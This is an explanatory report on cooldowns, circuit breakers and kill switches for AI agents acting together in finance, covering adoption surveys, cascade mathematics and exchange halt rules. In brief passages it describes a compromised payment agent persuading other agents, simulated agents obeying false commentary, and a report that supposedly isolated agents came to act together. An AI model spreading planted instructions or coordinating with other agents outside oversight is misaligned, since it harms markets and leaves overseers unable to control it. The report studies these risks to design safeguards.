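# Cooldowns and circuit breakers for AI agents that act together in financial operations

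## What are cooldowns and circuit breakers, and which agent activity would they govern?

Cooldowns and circuit breakers are automatic rules that slow or stop activity before a fault or panic spreads through a system. Stock exchanges have used circuit breakers since the late 1980s to halt trading after sharp price falls, and software engineers use the same name for code that stops calling a failing service. Regulators and firms are now considering similar controls for AI agents in finance. An AI agent is a system built on an AI model that takes actions, such as placing orders or making payments, rather than only giving advice. When many firms run agents on the same models and data, the agents' actions may coincide more often than independent decisions would. This correlated activity becomes a cascade when each round of actions causes more of the same. Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous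 financial AI* (2026) reports that the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee warned in November 2026 that increasingly autonomous AI could amplify market volatility and pressure on liquidity, the ready cash that firms need to meet their payments.

A hypothetical case shows what each control does. A thousand companies each keep £5 million at the same bank, and each has an AI agent to manage its cash. At 10:00 a news feed carries a false report that the bank has missed a payment. All the agents read the feed and start moving money to other banks within seconds. The false report is a common shock, an event that reaches many agents at once. Without controls, £5 billion could leave the bank within a minute.

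A **rate limit** caps the number or value of actions in a period. If each agent may send at most £1 million a minute, £1 billion leaves by 10:01 and the last of the £5 billion leaves by 10:05. The companies gain about four minutes in which somebody might correct the report, but the limit itself does not reduce the total that leaves.

A **cooldown** bars further action for a set period after an action or a stop. If each agent must also wait 30 minutes after any transfer of £1 million, the first £1 billion still leaves, but no more money moves until about half past ten. By then the bank may have shown that the report was false. If it has not, all thousand agents can start transferring money again within the same minute.

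A **circuit breaker** stops or slows activity when a measured quantity crosses a threshold (together, its trigger), and sets how activity restarts. Here the trigger might be £200 million of agent transfers out of the bank in any one minute. At a steady £1 billion a minute, the outflow trips the breaker after 12 seconds, and £4.8 billion stays at the bank. In a staged restart, the breaker might let a few small transfers through 15 minutes later as a test, then reopen fully only if the outflow stays low. A breaker's scope (what it stops) matters as much as its trigger, because a breaker that freezes every transfer out of the bank also delays a payroll due at ten past ten.

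A **kill switch** stops activity at once and does not restart it automatically. If a treasurer notices the first transfer and presses the switch, one agent stops and the other 999 keep running. If all the companies rent their agents from one software vendor, the vendor's switch could stop all 1,000. People would then have to decide when each agent may start again.

### Three settings in which agents may act

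The damage an agent can do before a control trips depends partly on how soon its actions become final. The table shows when actions usually become final under current market and payment rules, though details differ by country and payment system.

| Setting | One action | When it becomes final | Who can undo it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trading | An order, a price quote, or the cancellation of either | The trade binds both sides once the venue matches the order, often within a fraction of a second. In US shares, the securities and cash change hands one business day later | The agent's firm can cancel an unmatched order. After a match, the venue can cancel under its rules on erroneous trades, or both sides can agree to cancel |
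| Payments and deposits | A payment, or the transfer of a balance to another bank | Seconds for instant payments; hours or days for batch payments. Card payments stay open to dispute for weeks or months | After an instant payment the sender usually needs the recipient's consent or a court order. Card schemes can reverse a disputed payment |
| Back office | The approval of an invoice or refund, a match between two records, or a ledger entry | When the money goes out or the firm closes its books | The firm itself, by a correcting entry, until money leaves |

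A final payment is an irreversible action because no later step can undo it. A company can ask for its money back, or buy back shares that its agent sold by mistake, but it must pay the current price for the shares. If a treasurer moves a £1 million deposit and returns it to the original bank the same afternoon, once the false report is discredited, the company loses almost nothing, but the bank has still had to find the cash in the meantime.

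Back-office work eventually leads to payments. If an agent wrongly marks a thousand invoices as approved, staff can correct the records until the invoices are paid in the evening payment run. Refunds leave less time for correction, because approval and payment may be a single step.

*What do you do when your AI agent hallucinates with your money?* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes the Agentic Risk Standard, a proposal from researchers at Microsoft Research, Google DeepMind, Columbia University and two smaller organisations. Its main distinction is similar, separating tasks such as writing a report from tasks that move funds. For a written report, a third party can hold the fee until someone has checked the work. For a currency trade, the agent needs access to the client's capital before anyone can check the outcome, so the researchers propose collateral and a form of insurance. These would compensate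 a user after a loss but would not slow a thousand simultaneous transfers.

### How far agents had come by late 2026

Published adoption figures vary widely, and much of the variation comes from what counts as "using" an agent. For example, CNA's *Bank of England's Breeden signals new rules to govern agentic AI* reported in June 2026 that 52% of finance firms were already using agentic AI. That figure comes from the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *The 2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (2026) and combines the 29% of firms that were running pilots with the 23% that had gone further. The report defines agentic AI as systems that pursue a goal through autonomous sequences of steps, using tools and databases, so it includes agents that gather research and never access an account.

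The sample also leans towards firms enthusiastic about AI. The 352 firms volunteered between October 2025 and January 2026, and 203 of them were fintechs. The researchers caution that firms more engaged with AI may have been more likely to respond. The report also cites a survey by the chipmaker NVIDIA in which 42% of financial institutions were "using or assessing" agentic AI but only 21% had put agents into production.

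The Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), the UK's conduct regulator, published a more useful count in late 2026 in *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026). The law firm Lewis Silkin's *Key Lessons From The Bank Of England And FCA's 2026 Survey* (2026) reports that 80% of respondents had deployed agents and a further 14% planned to within a year. Most of those agents recommended actions, and people made the decisions and carried them out. Only 2% of respondents had deployed agents with broad autonomy. Even counting planned deployments, fewer than 10% expected agents to take high-impact steps such as executing trades or initiating payments.

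Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026) notes that the figures on agents come from only 105 full responses and describe the participants, not the whole sector. Two per cent is therefore about two firms. The percentages also don't reflect the size of firms. The ten largest users in the survey accounted for 43% of all reported AI systems, so one or two cautious or adventurous large banks could matter more than dozens of small ones.

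A report by the Cloud Security Alliance, a non-profit organisation, found that 62% of financial firms had deployed agents and that 93% of those firms, or 58% of all firms, gave the agents autonomy, according to CIO Dive. This is probably far above the 2% figure largely because that figure counts only "broad" autonomy. An agent that may close a support ticket without asking has some autonomy but doesn't need a circuit breaker. The UK figures are the better guide here because they single out trades and payments.

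**Trading.** The most detailed review of AI in trading is *AI in Trading* (2026), from the Financial Markets Standards Board, an industry body whose members include large trading firms. It draws on discussions with practitioners rather than a survey. It finds that AI most commonly supplies an input to a larger system. For example, an execution algorithm might use AI to forecast prices and volumes, while conventional code splits the order and decides when to send each piece. Some firms also let AI choose the trading venue. The review finds no market-facing AI that runs without human supervision, and no known use of generative AI in direct trading applications.

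Other accounts agree, though not all are independent. Sarah Breeden, a deputy governor of the Bank of England, said in June that trading firms mostly used autonomous AI for lower-risk tasks such as research (*Agents of change*, 2026), but she cited the FMSB review as her evidence. According to the Chinese news site 凤凰网 (*AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权*, 2026), the Financial Times reported in November that JPMorgan, Goldman Sachs, Citadel and Bridgewater did not let AI decide trades on its own.

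However, "human supervision" does not require a person to approve each order. Many firms already leave most trading decisions to automated processes. In one of FMSB's illustrative cases, a machine-learning model adjusts client prices in real time, with fixed limits between the model and the market. Whether that model counts as an agent depends on the definition, but a circuit breaker designed only for chatbots with brokerage accounts would not cover it.

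**Payments and deposits.** In June, Breeden said that consumers and merchants mainly used agents for recommendations and that humans still executed the payment, although technology firms and payment systems were working to automate that step. *FCA sets out AI good and poor practice for UK firms* (The Paypers, 2026) reports that by October the FCA was saying agents could already manage payments and investments and transact with other agents. That statement describes what the technology can do and doesn't show how many people let agents do it. According to Legal 500, an FCA official also told a parliamentary committee that month about several pilots of agent-led payments among applicants to the regulator's testing programmes.

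Corporate treasury, the setting of the invented case, is harder to judge. Both the Cambridge and the UK surveys covered financial firms, but the treasurers who move deposits mostly work for those firms' customers. Within finance, the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance counted 76 firms piloting or using AI of any kind for treasury and balance-sheet management, compared with 273 for process automation. A thousand treasury agents at one bank is a scenario to prepare for, but no survey shows that it exists today.

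Agents had probably gone furthest in the **back office**. Lewis Silkin describes UK firms as willing to use them for internal productivity, coding and customer communications. Process automation tops the Cambridge list of uses, with 79% of firms at least piloting it, but that figure covers any AI and does not separate systems that draft ledger entries from those that post them. Few UK firms expected agents to initiate payments, so a person presumably still releases the money at most of them.

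### Why limits on each agent do not limit the total

In the invented case, the bank lost £1 billion even though no agent broke its rate limit. Each agent sent £1 million in the first minute, as its owner allowed, so a risk manager at any one of the companies would have seen a single permitted transfer.

If *N* agents may each send up to *c* in a minute, the total can reach *N* × *c*. On an ordinary morning, perhaps five of the thousand agents make a large payment in any given minute, so £5 million leaves and nobody notices. To guarantee that the outflow never exceeds £200 million a minute, the companies would have to cut each agent's limit from £1 million to £200,000, and some could then no longer pay a large supplier on time. A limit high enough for normal business is therefore safe for the bank only if the agents act at different times. The possible outflow also doubles if another thousand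 companies adopt the same agent with the same limit, even though nobody has relaxed a rule.

Trading firms' limits have the same gap. FMSB describes controls outside the AI that check its output before it reaches the market: price bands, maximum order sizes and caps on a firm's position. These limit what one firm's model can do or lose. In one of the review's hypothetical cases, two large dealers independently deploy learning agents to quote prices for corporate bonds. Both agents respond to the same signal by withdrawing their quotes together, and prices jump. A maximum order size has no effect on a dealer that stops quoting, and a kill switch at either firm would further reduce the market's capacity to trade.

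FMSB answers that any highly automated system poses this problem, as do human traders on a smaller scale, and that firms already address it by validating, monitoring and testing their models. The first point is fair, but the second is less convincing because a dealer can test its own agent thoroughly and still not know how a competitor's agent will respond to the same signal.

Only an institution that can see the total can enforce a limit on it. A bank can add up the money leaving its own accounts, an exchange can watch the orders on its own venue, and a software vendor can count the actions of its own clients' agents. Breeden has also raised the possibility of market-wide stops. A total limit treats individual agents more crudely than a limit on each one. With a ceiling of £200 million, the first 200 companies in the example move their £1 million each and the other 800 have to wait, including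 any that had never reacted to the report and only wanted to pay a supplier.

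## Why would many agents act at once, and when does that become a cascade?

All thousand agents in the invented bank case moved money because they had read the same false report. They could also have reacted to each other's withdrawals, or passed a rumour directly to one another. The three causes would look much alike to the bank, because in each case a large sum leaves within minutes. But a control that works against one cause may do little against another.

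### Three causes

**Common shock.** In 2000, a fake press release cost the US technology company Emulex $2.2 billion in 16 minutes. Wang and Saxena (2026), in *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?*, showed the release to three large language models (LLMs), and all three sold their entire holding. The researchers then simulated a market with 400 agents that made decisions the way these models did. A single fake headline crashed the market in every run, because each agent sold everything in one order and all the orders arrived within one decision cycle. The agents didn't need to watch each other to do this. Controls against a common shock therefore have to act before the orders go out, for example by making an agent confirm a headline with a second source.

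**Feedback through prices or balances** occurs when each agent's action changes a number that other agents watch. Kohli (2026), in *Decorrelating the Advice Layer*, gives the example of October 1987, when investors managed $60–90 billion of shares under "portfolio insurance" formulas that sold as prices fell. The sales pushed prices lower, which triggered more sales. Wang and Saxena found a similar effect in a simulation without false news, where 400 agents whose model sold when prices fell deepened a crash from 9.2% to 17.3%. If treasury agents can see a bank's cash shrinking, the first withdrawals can likewise prompt more. Confirming the news would not help, because the fall is real, so a control has to slow the selling or interrupt the agents' reaction to it.

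**Contagion from agent to agent.** Suppose an attacker tampers with a supplier's payment agent, which then warns customers' agents that their bank is unsafe. Each of those agents repeats the warning to its own contacts. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* (Nagaraj and Lee, 2026) describes two routes for this kind of spread, which are shared tools and logins, and persuasion. *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (2026) notes that language models tend to favour answers that agree with a user's stated position, even when accuracy suffers. They may treat messages from other agents the same way, which would make them easy to persuade. The natural control is to restrict which agents can reach each other. A breaker that monitors prices or payments would detect nothing until the compromised agents started to move money.

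A real panic could involve all of these at once, and Nagaraj and Lee argue that they cannot be distinguished from totals alone. A hidden common factor, a chain of triggered events and simple imitation can all produce the same cluster of actions. To tell them apart, an investigator would need an unrelated change in who could contact whom, such as an outage that cut off messaging for half of the agents. The bank can stop the outflow without knowing its cause, but it needs to know the cause to restart safely. Once someone has corrected a false report, most agents should have no reason to keep withdrawing, but an agent that an attacker has tampered with will continue.

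### How many independent decisions stand behind a million agents?

Kohli, an independent researcher, studied agents that manage savings for millions of clients and derived a formula for the "effective number of independent decision-makers" among them:

effective number = 1 / [(1 − *h*) × *C*], where *C* = ρ + (1 − ρ) × *H*

The symbols have these meanings:

- *H* measures how concentrated the model providers are. It is the sum of their squared market shares, and also the chance that two clients picked at random use the same provider. One provider had 80.5% of worldwide chatbot use in September 2026, which puts *H* at 0.66.
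- ρ (rho) is the share of the variation in the models' views that is common to all providers. Kohli sets it at 0.48.
- *h* is the share of the variation in agents' views that comes from each client's own circumstances. Kohli sets it at 0.4.
- *C*, the effective concentration, combines the overlap between providers with the overlap within each one.

The formula comes from the average correlation between the views of two randomly chosen agents. If both use the same provider, they share everything except the personal part, so their correlation is 1 − *h*, or 0.6. If they use different providers, they share only what all models have in common, and the correlation falls to 0.6 × 0.48, or 0.29. Two agents have the same provider 66% of the time, so the average correlation is about 0.49, which equals (1 − *h*) × *C*.

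Averaging many opinions cancels their independent random errors, but not the errors they share. If agents' opinions have an average correlation of 0.49, the average opinion of a million agents still has about 49% of the variance (the usual statistical measure of spread) of one agent's opinion. Averaging the opinions of two independent people would halve the variance, so the effective number of independent opinions among the million agents is 1/0.49, or about 2.0.

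| Providers | *H* | Average correlation | Effective number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone uses one provider | 1 | 0.60 | 1.7 |
| Shares of consumer chatbot use, September 2026 | 0.66 | 0.49 | 2.0 |
| Shares of business spending on models, December 2025 | 0.28 | 0.38 | 2.7 |
| Perfect diversity | 0 | 0.29 | 3.5 |

Even perfect diversity raises the number only to 3.5, because models from different companies still share 48% of their variation. Ross, So and colleagues (2026) measured this share in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*. They gave seven language models 64 trading scenarios that varied the gap between a share's price and its true value, the recent price trend, volatility and analysts' opinions. They then removed the part of each model's trading that the price gap explained and compared what was left. The remainder had a variance of 0.021 for a single model, and averaging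 across any number of models could not bring it below 0.010, roughly half as much.

More capable pairs of models behaved more alike, while a shared provider made no significant difference, so a regulator may not reduce the risk by spreading firms across providers. The evidence is thin, though. Seven models make only 21 pairs, and the pairs are not independent because each model appears in six of them. The leftover part also includes sensible reactions to trends and analysts' opinions, so much of the overlap may not be error.

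The value of *h* is the weakest input. Kohli gives no measurement of it and varies it between 0.2 and 0.9 in other simulations. Over that range, with the other inputs unchanged, the formula gives results from about 1.5 to 12. *H* is uncertain too, because it reflects how many people use each chatbot rather than how much money each model manages. The figure of 2.0 is therefore an illustration. The more reliable result is that the effective number stops growing as clients are added, so the ten-millionth client adds almost nothing to the variety of opinion. Wang and Saxena similarly report that a prediction-market study found ten AI forecasters were worth about 1.4 independent ones.

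A low effective number doesn't mean that everyone will sell at once. Kohli also built a simulation from the returns of 20 large US shares from 1990 to 2022, using rule-following software in place of language models. The worst market-wide falls were no larger when all the agents used one provider than when their views were independent. An agent that comes to prefer one share usually funds the purchase by selling another, so shared opinions crowd clients into the same shares but take little money out of the market. Market-wide selling came mainly from automatic risk rules, which cut clients' holdings when volatility rose or losses passed a limit.

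Concentration did matter when the shock came through a single provider. Kohli fed false pessimism into the agents' forecasts for five days. When it reached every provider, the market fell by about 1.2%, whether one provider dominated or ten had equal shares. When it reached only one provider, the fall depended on that provider's size: 1.05% for a provider with 80% of the agents, 0.67% for one with 40%, and 0.19% for one of ten equal providers. Using several providers therefore limits the damage from a faulty model update, but not from a faulty news feed that all the models read.

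### When does one action cause more than one further action?

Whether a burst of activity becomes a cascade depends on the **loop gain**, which is how much further action one unit of action causes. Suppose agents manage 20% of a market, and the agents managing half of that money sell 1% of their holdings for every 1% fall in price. Suppose also that selling 1% of the whole market lowers the price by 5%. If bad news lowers the price by 1%, these agents sell 1% of a tenth of the market, or 0.1% of the whole, which lowers the price by another 0.5%. The next round of sales lowers it by 0.25%, the one after by 0.125%, and the total fall approaches 2%.

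The loop gain, *k*, in this example is 0.5, because each round is half the size of the one before. It is the product of four quantities:

*k* = agents' share of the market × fraction of their money under the rule × amount sold per unit of price fall × price fall per unit sold

The rounds add up to 1 + *k* + *k*² + …, which equals 1/(1 − *k*) when *k* is below 1. A loop gain of 0.5 doubles the initial move, 0.8 multiplies it by five, and 0.95 multiplies it by twenty. When *k* reaches 1, each round is as big as the last and the price keeps falling. Above 1, the rounds grow until something outside the loop stops them, such as a trading halt or the agents running out of shares to sell.

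The total rises slowly at first and then steeply. In the example, if the agents' share of the market grows from 20% to 32%, *k* rises from 0.5 to 0.8 and a 1% shock becomes a fall of 5% instead of 2%. At a share of 40%, *k* reaches 1. A supervisor who had watched the market absorb several small shocks at a share of 20% might badly underestimate the fall that similar shocks would cause at 32%.

Real markets may be less prone to cascades than this formula suggests, because it assumes that doubling the sales doubles the fall in price, whereas large sales tend to move prices less than proportionately. Kohli's main simulation assumes that four times the unabsorbed selling moves the price only twice as far. The loop gain then shrinks as selling builds up, and no cascade ran away at any agent share Kohli tested, up to 15%. Even in a harsher version, with proportional price moves and every agent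 following risk rules, the estimated loop gain reached only 0.06 when agents held 20% of the market.

The agents did damage even without a runaway cascade. Kohli measured the five-day falls caused by the agents' own trading. The fall exceeded in only the worst 1% of periods grew from 0.62% when agents held 1% of the market to 1.41% at 5% and 2.16% at 15%. In replays of past crashes, agents holding 10% of the market deepened the 2020 fall by about 8.6 percentage points. They made the 2008 low slightly shallower, because they sold early in that slower decline and bought back before the bottom. This suggests that fast crashes are the greater concern. The loop gain also rises with volatility, because buyers become scarcer and each sale moves the price further, so a measurement from a calm month may understate the gain in a volatile one.

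#### The same condition for contagion

Nagaraj and Lee, economists at the US Federal Reserve writing in a personal capacity, reach a matching result for contagion in Theorem 3.3. They treat each harmful action as an event that can trigger further events at other agents. The branching ratio, η (eta), is the average number of further events that one event directly triggers, and it corresponds to *k*. If events start on their own at a rate of μ (mu) per agent, the long-run rate is μ/(1 − η). When η is 0.5, one original event leads to an average of two events, counting itself. When η is 0.8, it leads to five, and when η is 1 or above, there is no stable rate.

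To estimate *k*, a supervisor needs to know how much agents sell as prices fall and how many buyers the market has. Estimating η instead requires knowing which agents can contact each other and how often a contact succeeds. In Nagaraj and Lee's model, if η is 1.5, splitting the agents into two isolated groups halves it to 0.75, and the events settle at four times their original rate. Splitting them into three groups lowers η to 0.5. This assumes that agents don't replace the contacts they lose in other groups. If they made new contacts inside their own group, η would fall by less or perhaps not at all.

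Persuasion can cause an outbreak in a system that looks safe on technical grounds. In one of Nagaraj and Lee's simulations, each compromised agent infected an average of 0.8 others through shared tools, too few to sustain an outbreak. Messages that persuaded another 0.4 agents raised the total to 1.2, and the outbreak reached 31% of all agents. Nagaraj and Lee chose these values to show the mechanism, and no one has measured η for agents in finance. Still, a payment firm could learn from this that checking that agents don't share passwords is not enough if they can freely send each other instructions.

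A common shock can do harm without any loop gain. In the bank case, £5 billion could leave in a single wave even if *k* were zero. If there is also a loop, the total is the initial burst multiplied by 1/(1 − *k*). For example, if a false report initially moves £1 billion and *k* is 0.8, £5 billion eventually leaves. Halving the initial burst, perhaps with a tighter rate limit, halves the total to £2.5 billion. Halving *k* to 0.4 instead cuts the total to about £1.7 billion. A control that weakens the agents' reactions to each other helps most when the loop gain is high. When *k* is near zero, that control does almost nothing, and only a limit on the initial burst helps.

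### Do language-model agents herd?

In economics, herding means ignoring your own information to follow other people. Agents that independently reach the same conclusion from the same news are correlated, but they are not herding. A cooldown may calm traders who were following the crowd, but agents with the same model and the same news may make the same decision after it ends.

Experiments suggest that language models herd less than people do. Hansen and Lee (2025), in *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI*, used language models to replicate classic laboratory studies of herding in investment decisions. The models relied mainly on their own private information and followed market trends less than human participants had, but changes to the experiment could induce them to herd when that was the best choice. *LLM Agents Do Not Replicate Human Market Traders* (2025) put language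 models into an experimental market that has historically produced bubbles and crashes among people. Prices mostly stayed close to the asset's true value. The models also ended with more similar portfolios than human traders do, which suggests that their strategies vary less. A market of such models may have fewer bubbles, but the models would be more likely to make the same mistake together.

*Dissecting AI Trading* (2026), however, found that language-model traders reproduced familiar human habits, including a tendency to expect recent price moves to continue. Such traders buy because prices have risen and sell because they have fallen, which can start a feedback loop. The design of the experiments may explain part of the disagreement between these results. *Machine Spirits* (2026) found a wide range of behaviour across different models and argues that earlier experiments may have looked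 stable because they included too few kinds of agent.

Ross and colleagues' market simulation shows that much depends on the information agents share. Over 100 rounds, the true value of an asset jumped from 100 to 120 and later dropped to 90. In each run, copies of one language model traded alongside "noise traders", who bought and sold at random. With accurate information, the price followed the true value more closely as language models replaced noise traders.

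The researchers then added eight comments to every agent's information in every round, all claiming that the displayed value was 25–30% too high. When language models made up the whole market, the average pricing error was five to seven times what noise traders alone produced. Every order had pushed the price towards the true value under neutral commentary. Under the false commentary, that share fell to 68% for a Gemini model, 54% for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 42% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, the most capable of the three.

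The test was severe, and the comments also told the agents to trade on the lower estimate, so some of the error may reflect obedience rather than poor judgement. The researchers also ran each condition only three times. But the agents could go wrong together without imitating one another, because they had all read the same comments. A finding that language models rarely herd is therefore little reassurance about the effect of a false report.

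Some trading agents don't use language models. *Financial stability in the age of artificial intelligence* (Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues, 2026), a European Central Bank bulletin published in May, compared language models with Q-learning. In Q-learning, software learns by trial and error which actions bring the highest rewards. The agents held shares in a simulated investment fund and had to decide whether to withdraw their money. If too many withdrew, the fund could fail and those who stayed might get nothing, much as in a bank run.

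All the Q-learning investors withdrew, even when the fund was healthy enough to survive everyone leaving. During training, withdrawing had always paid a small amount, while staying had sometimes paid nothing. Each time staying paid nothing, the software rated it lower, until it stopped trying it. Language-model investors never withdrew when the fund was strong. When the fund was in the middle range of strength, where the best choice depends on what others do, they were unpredictable because identical models with identical instructions formed different expectations about each other.

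A cooldown would probably have little effect on the Q-learning investors, because they had already learned to withdraw before any shock arrived. After the pause they would withdraw again unless someone retrained them. Language models may respond better to new information. When each one received its own slightly inaccurate signal about the fund's health, their expectations converged and they took the same action. That makes them easier to predict but also more likely to move together, so whether new information helps depends on whether it favours staying or leaving.

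Central banks have begun their own tests. According to Insurance Journal (2026), Breeden told Parliament's Treasury Committee in April that the Bank of England's testing would focus on herding that could amplify sell-offs in stressed markets. In *Project Logos* (2026), the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which serves central banks, is working with the Bank of England and Germany's Bundesbank. They will compare language-model portfolio managers with rule-based ones in a simulated market, and look for conditions that make decisions more or less correlated. The BIS listed the project as ongoing in June 2026, and its description gave no results.

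### What has happened in live markets?

Retail customers already use agents that can trade for them. Wang and Saxena report that Robinhood, a US retail broker, had more than 150,000 agentic trading accounts by September 2026. The UK survey of financial firms would not have counted such accounts because they belong to customers. The number of accounts does not show how much money the agents control or how many of them may trade without asking the customer.

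The evidence that such agents could set off a cascade still comes from models and simulations. Neither Kohli nor Ross and colleagues report a cascade of language-model agents in live finance, and Kohli says that data on agents' combined trading "do not yet exist at scale". Both works draw their real examples from older technology. Besides portfolio insurance in 1987, Kohli cites August 2007, when computer-driven share funds with similar holdings cut their positions together. Those events show that shared rules can synchronise sales by separate firms, but not how often language-model agents would do the same, because the older programs followed fixed formulas and did not read the news or exchange messages. Outside finance, METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reported in August 2026 that supposedly isolated AI agents had come to act together.

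The risk could be large even in a quiet market. In one of Kohli's simulated decades, annual volatility was 19.5% without agents and 19.7% when agents held 15% of the market, a difference too small to notice. The effect appeared only in the worst few days. To anticipate it, a supervisor would need to know how much agents across many firms were buying and selling in total, and how strongly that total responded to the previous day's prices.

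## How do exchange circuit breakers work, and do they calm markets?

An exchange's circuit breaker measures only prices, so the exchange can interrupt a cascade without knowing who is selling or why, and the same rules apply to AI agents and everyone else. These breakers have a long record to judge them by, but nearly all of it comes from markets where the traders were people and older software.

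### The US market-wide breaker

On 19 October 1987 the Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of 30 large US companies, fell 508 points, or 22.6% (IEX, *Price discovery during market wide circuit breakers part 1*). The Brady Task Force (1988), the presidential inquiry into the crash, argued for trading halts that exchanges had planned and coordinated in advance, as an alternative to what it called "the unavoidable circuit breakers of chaos and system failure".

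The exchanges adopted their first market-wide breaker later in 1988. The *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker (“MWCB”) Working Group* (2021), a review by the exchanges with advisers from six trading and investment firms, describes its history. The original rule stopped trading for one hour after a fall of 250 points and for two hours after a fall of 400. In 1988, 250 points was about 12% of the index. By January 1997, share prices had risen so much that it was only about 4%, so a percentage fall one-third as large could stop trading. The exchanges raised the thresholds that month and switched to percentages in 1998.

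The current rule compares the S&P 500, an index of 500 large US companies, with its close on the previous trading day. The exchange MIAX Pearl (2026) set out the thresholds in a September filing. The index levels below assume a previous close of 7,000.

| Fall | Index level | What happens to US shares and share options |
|---|---|---|
| 7% | 6,510 | Trading stops for 15 minutes |
| 13% | 6,090 | Trading stops for another 15 minutes |
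| 20% | 5,600 | Trading stops for the day, and no exchange reopens before 4:00 a.m. on the next trading day |

Only a fall in the index triggers a halt. The 7% and 13% halts can each happen only once a day, and only between 9:30 a.m. and 3:25 p.m. New York time. The 20% halt can happen at any time during the regular trading day, which ends at 4:00 p.m.

A halt depends on a chain of messages. A central system, the securities information processor, receives a new index value every second. When the index has fallen 7%, the processor broadcasts a warning to the whole market, and the exchange that lists each share sends a halt message for that share. The options exchanges then stop trading too. After 15 minutes, each listing exchange holds an auction to find a reopening price for each of its shares, and other venues wait for that auction before they resume trading in the share.

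When share trading halted in March 2020, staff at CME, the Chicago futures exchange, learned of each halt on a conference call and stopped trading in share-index futures (contracts to buy or sell at a later date) by hand. They did this about a minute after each halt began, and traders exchanged some 4,400 contracts in those gaps. Since October 2020, CME has reopened these futures after ten minutes so that share traders can see a price before their own market reopens.

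### Price bands on single shares

One company's share price can collapse while the index barely moves, so US exchanges also run a "limit up-limit down" (LULD) system, which blocks trades too far from a share's recent price. The LULD Plan Operating Committee's *Annual Report for 2025* (2026) describes the system.

Suppose a large company's shares have traded at an average of $25 over the past five minutes. That average is the reference price, and for most large companies the price bands are 5% above and below it, here $26.25 and $23.75. A very large sell order then uses up the offers to buy until the cheapest shares on sale cost $23.75. The share enters a **limit state**, in which trades may still happen at $23.75 but not below it. If buyers take the shares on offer or the seller cancels the order within 15 seconds, normal trading continues. Otherwise the home exchange declares a five-minute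 **trading pause**, followed by a reopening auction.

Most smaller companies have bands of 10%, and shares priced at $3 or less have wider ones. For large companies the bands double in the last 25 minutes of the day, when heavy trading tends to move prices.

In 2025, US shares and exchange-traded funds (funds that trade like shares) entered 97,195 limit states. Only 10,763 of these became pauses, about 43 a day, mostly in smaller companies. In the other cases, roughly eight in nine, buyers arrived or sellers withdrew within 15 seconds. We can't tell from these counts whether the limit state brought the buyers in or they would have come anyway.

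The bands limit how fast a share's price can move, while the market-wide breaker halts trading once the market has fallen far enough. Because the bands' reference price moves with the market price, a share that falls steadily by 4% every five minutes stays inside its bands even though it loses 39% in an hour. If the whole market fell at that rate, it would trigger the 7% halt within ten minutes.

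### What changes overnight

The News International's *Wall Street goes 23/5 from Dec 6* (2026) reported on 4 December that five US exchanges, led by Nasdaq and NYSE Arca, would start trading shares for 23 hours each weekday from 6 December. The new session runs from 9:00 p.m. to 4:00 a.m. The market-wide circuit breaker does not cover it because the breaker counts only falls during regular hours.

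Price bands do apply overnight, in a looser form. *Joint Industry Plan; Order Granting Approval of the Twenty-Seventh Amendment* (2026), an order from the SEC, the US markets regulator, sets them at 20% for most shares. Exchanges use two prices, the official close and the last standard-sized trade by 7:45 p.m. They set the lower band 20% below the lower price and the upper band 20% above the higher one. If a share closes at $100 and falls to $90 by 7:45 p.m. on poor results, it can trade between $72 and $120 all night.

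Trading does not pause automatically when a share hits a price band overnight. Staff at the home exchange may halt the share if they think it necessary, and the halt then lasts until the session ends. The SEC order describes these rules as a first step, and the exchanges will use data from the first months to propose permanent ones.

The overnight market is thin. Gupta reports in *Nasdaq, NYSE to begin 23-hour US stock trading on December 6* that overnight trading made up less than 1% of US share volume, and the spread, the gap between the best buying and selling prices, was about three times as wide as in the daytime. An AI agent can trade at 2:00 a.m. as easily as at noon, but fewer people are awake to buy what it sells or question a false headline.

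Under the old rule, the strictest halt closed the market for "the remainder of the trading day" after a 20% fall. With longer trading hours, that wording would have unintentionally allowed trading to restart at 9:00 p.m. the same evening, so MIAX Pearl and the other exchanges agreed to keep the 4:00 a.m. restart. MIAX Pearl argues in its filing that investors need time to evaluate what happened, that large institutions may not trade overnight at first, and that the 20% bands could stop prices from adjusting after such a fall.

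### European volatility auctions

European exchanges rely more on pausing trading in individual securities. When a security's price moves too far, the exchange typically switches it from continuous trading to an auction. Traders submit orders for a few minutes, and the exchange then carries out as many as it can at a single price.

*Market impacts of circuit breakers* (Guillaumie, Loiacono and colleagues, 2020), a study from the EU's markets regulator, ESMA, describes two kinds of trigger. A static trigger compares the price with a fixed point, such as yesterday's close, and tends to catch a gradual move over the day. A dynamic trigger compares the price with the last trade and catches a sudden jump, such as one caused by a mistyped order. EU law requires venues to be able to halt or constrain trading after a large price move, but in the system the study describes, each venue sets its own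 thresholds.

An auction interrupts feedback through prices because no trade takes place until all the orders are in. But agents could still react to the provisional price that exchanges usually publish during the auction.

### Why a halt might help, and why it might hurt

Greenwald and Stein (1991) made the classic case for circuit breakers in *Transactional Risk, Market Crashes, and the Role of Circuit Breakers*. Both economists had worked on the Brady report. Their argument starts with a buyer's uncertainty about the price an order will get. Suppose an investor thinks a share is worth $95 and sees it at $90 in a fast-falling market. An order to buy at any price might go through at $97 if the market rebounds first. An order to buy at $90 or less avoids that risk, but it is most likely to go through if the sellers know something the investor doesn't.

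Cautious buyers may therefore stay out just when sellers need them, letting the price fall below what those buyers would have paid. A well-designed halt gives them time to see how much is for sale and decide what to pay. Greenwald and Stein's models show that such a halt can help a market absorb a very large burst of orders.

Such a halt works best when the fall has little to do with what companies are worth. Guillaumie and colleagues distinguish temporary price swings, caused by traders who need cash or follow the market's mood, from lasting changes caused by real news. If a company has lost half its income, a halt only delays the new price, and the shares may move violently when trading resumes. In the earlier bank example, a pause would help far more if the report of a missed payment were false than if it were true.

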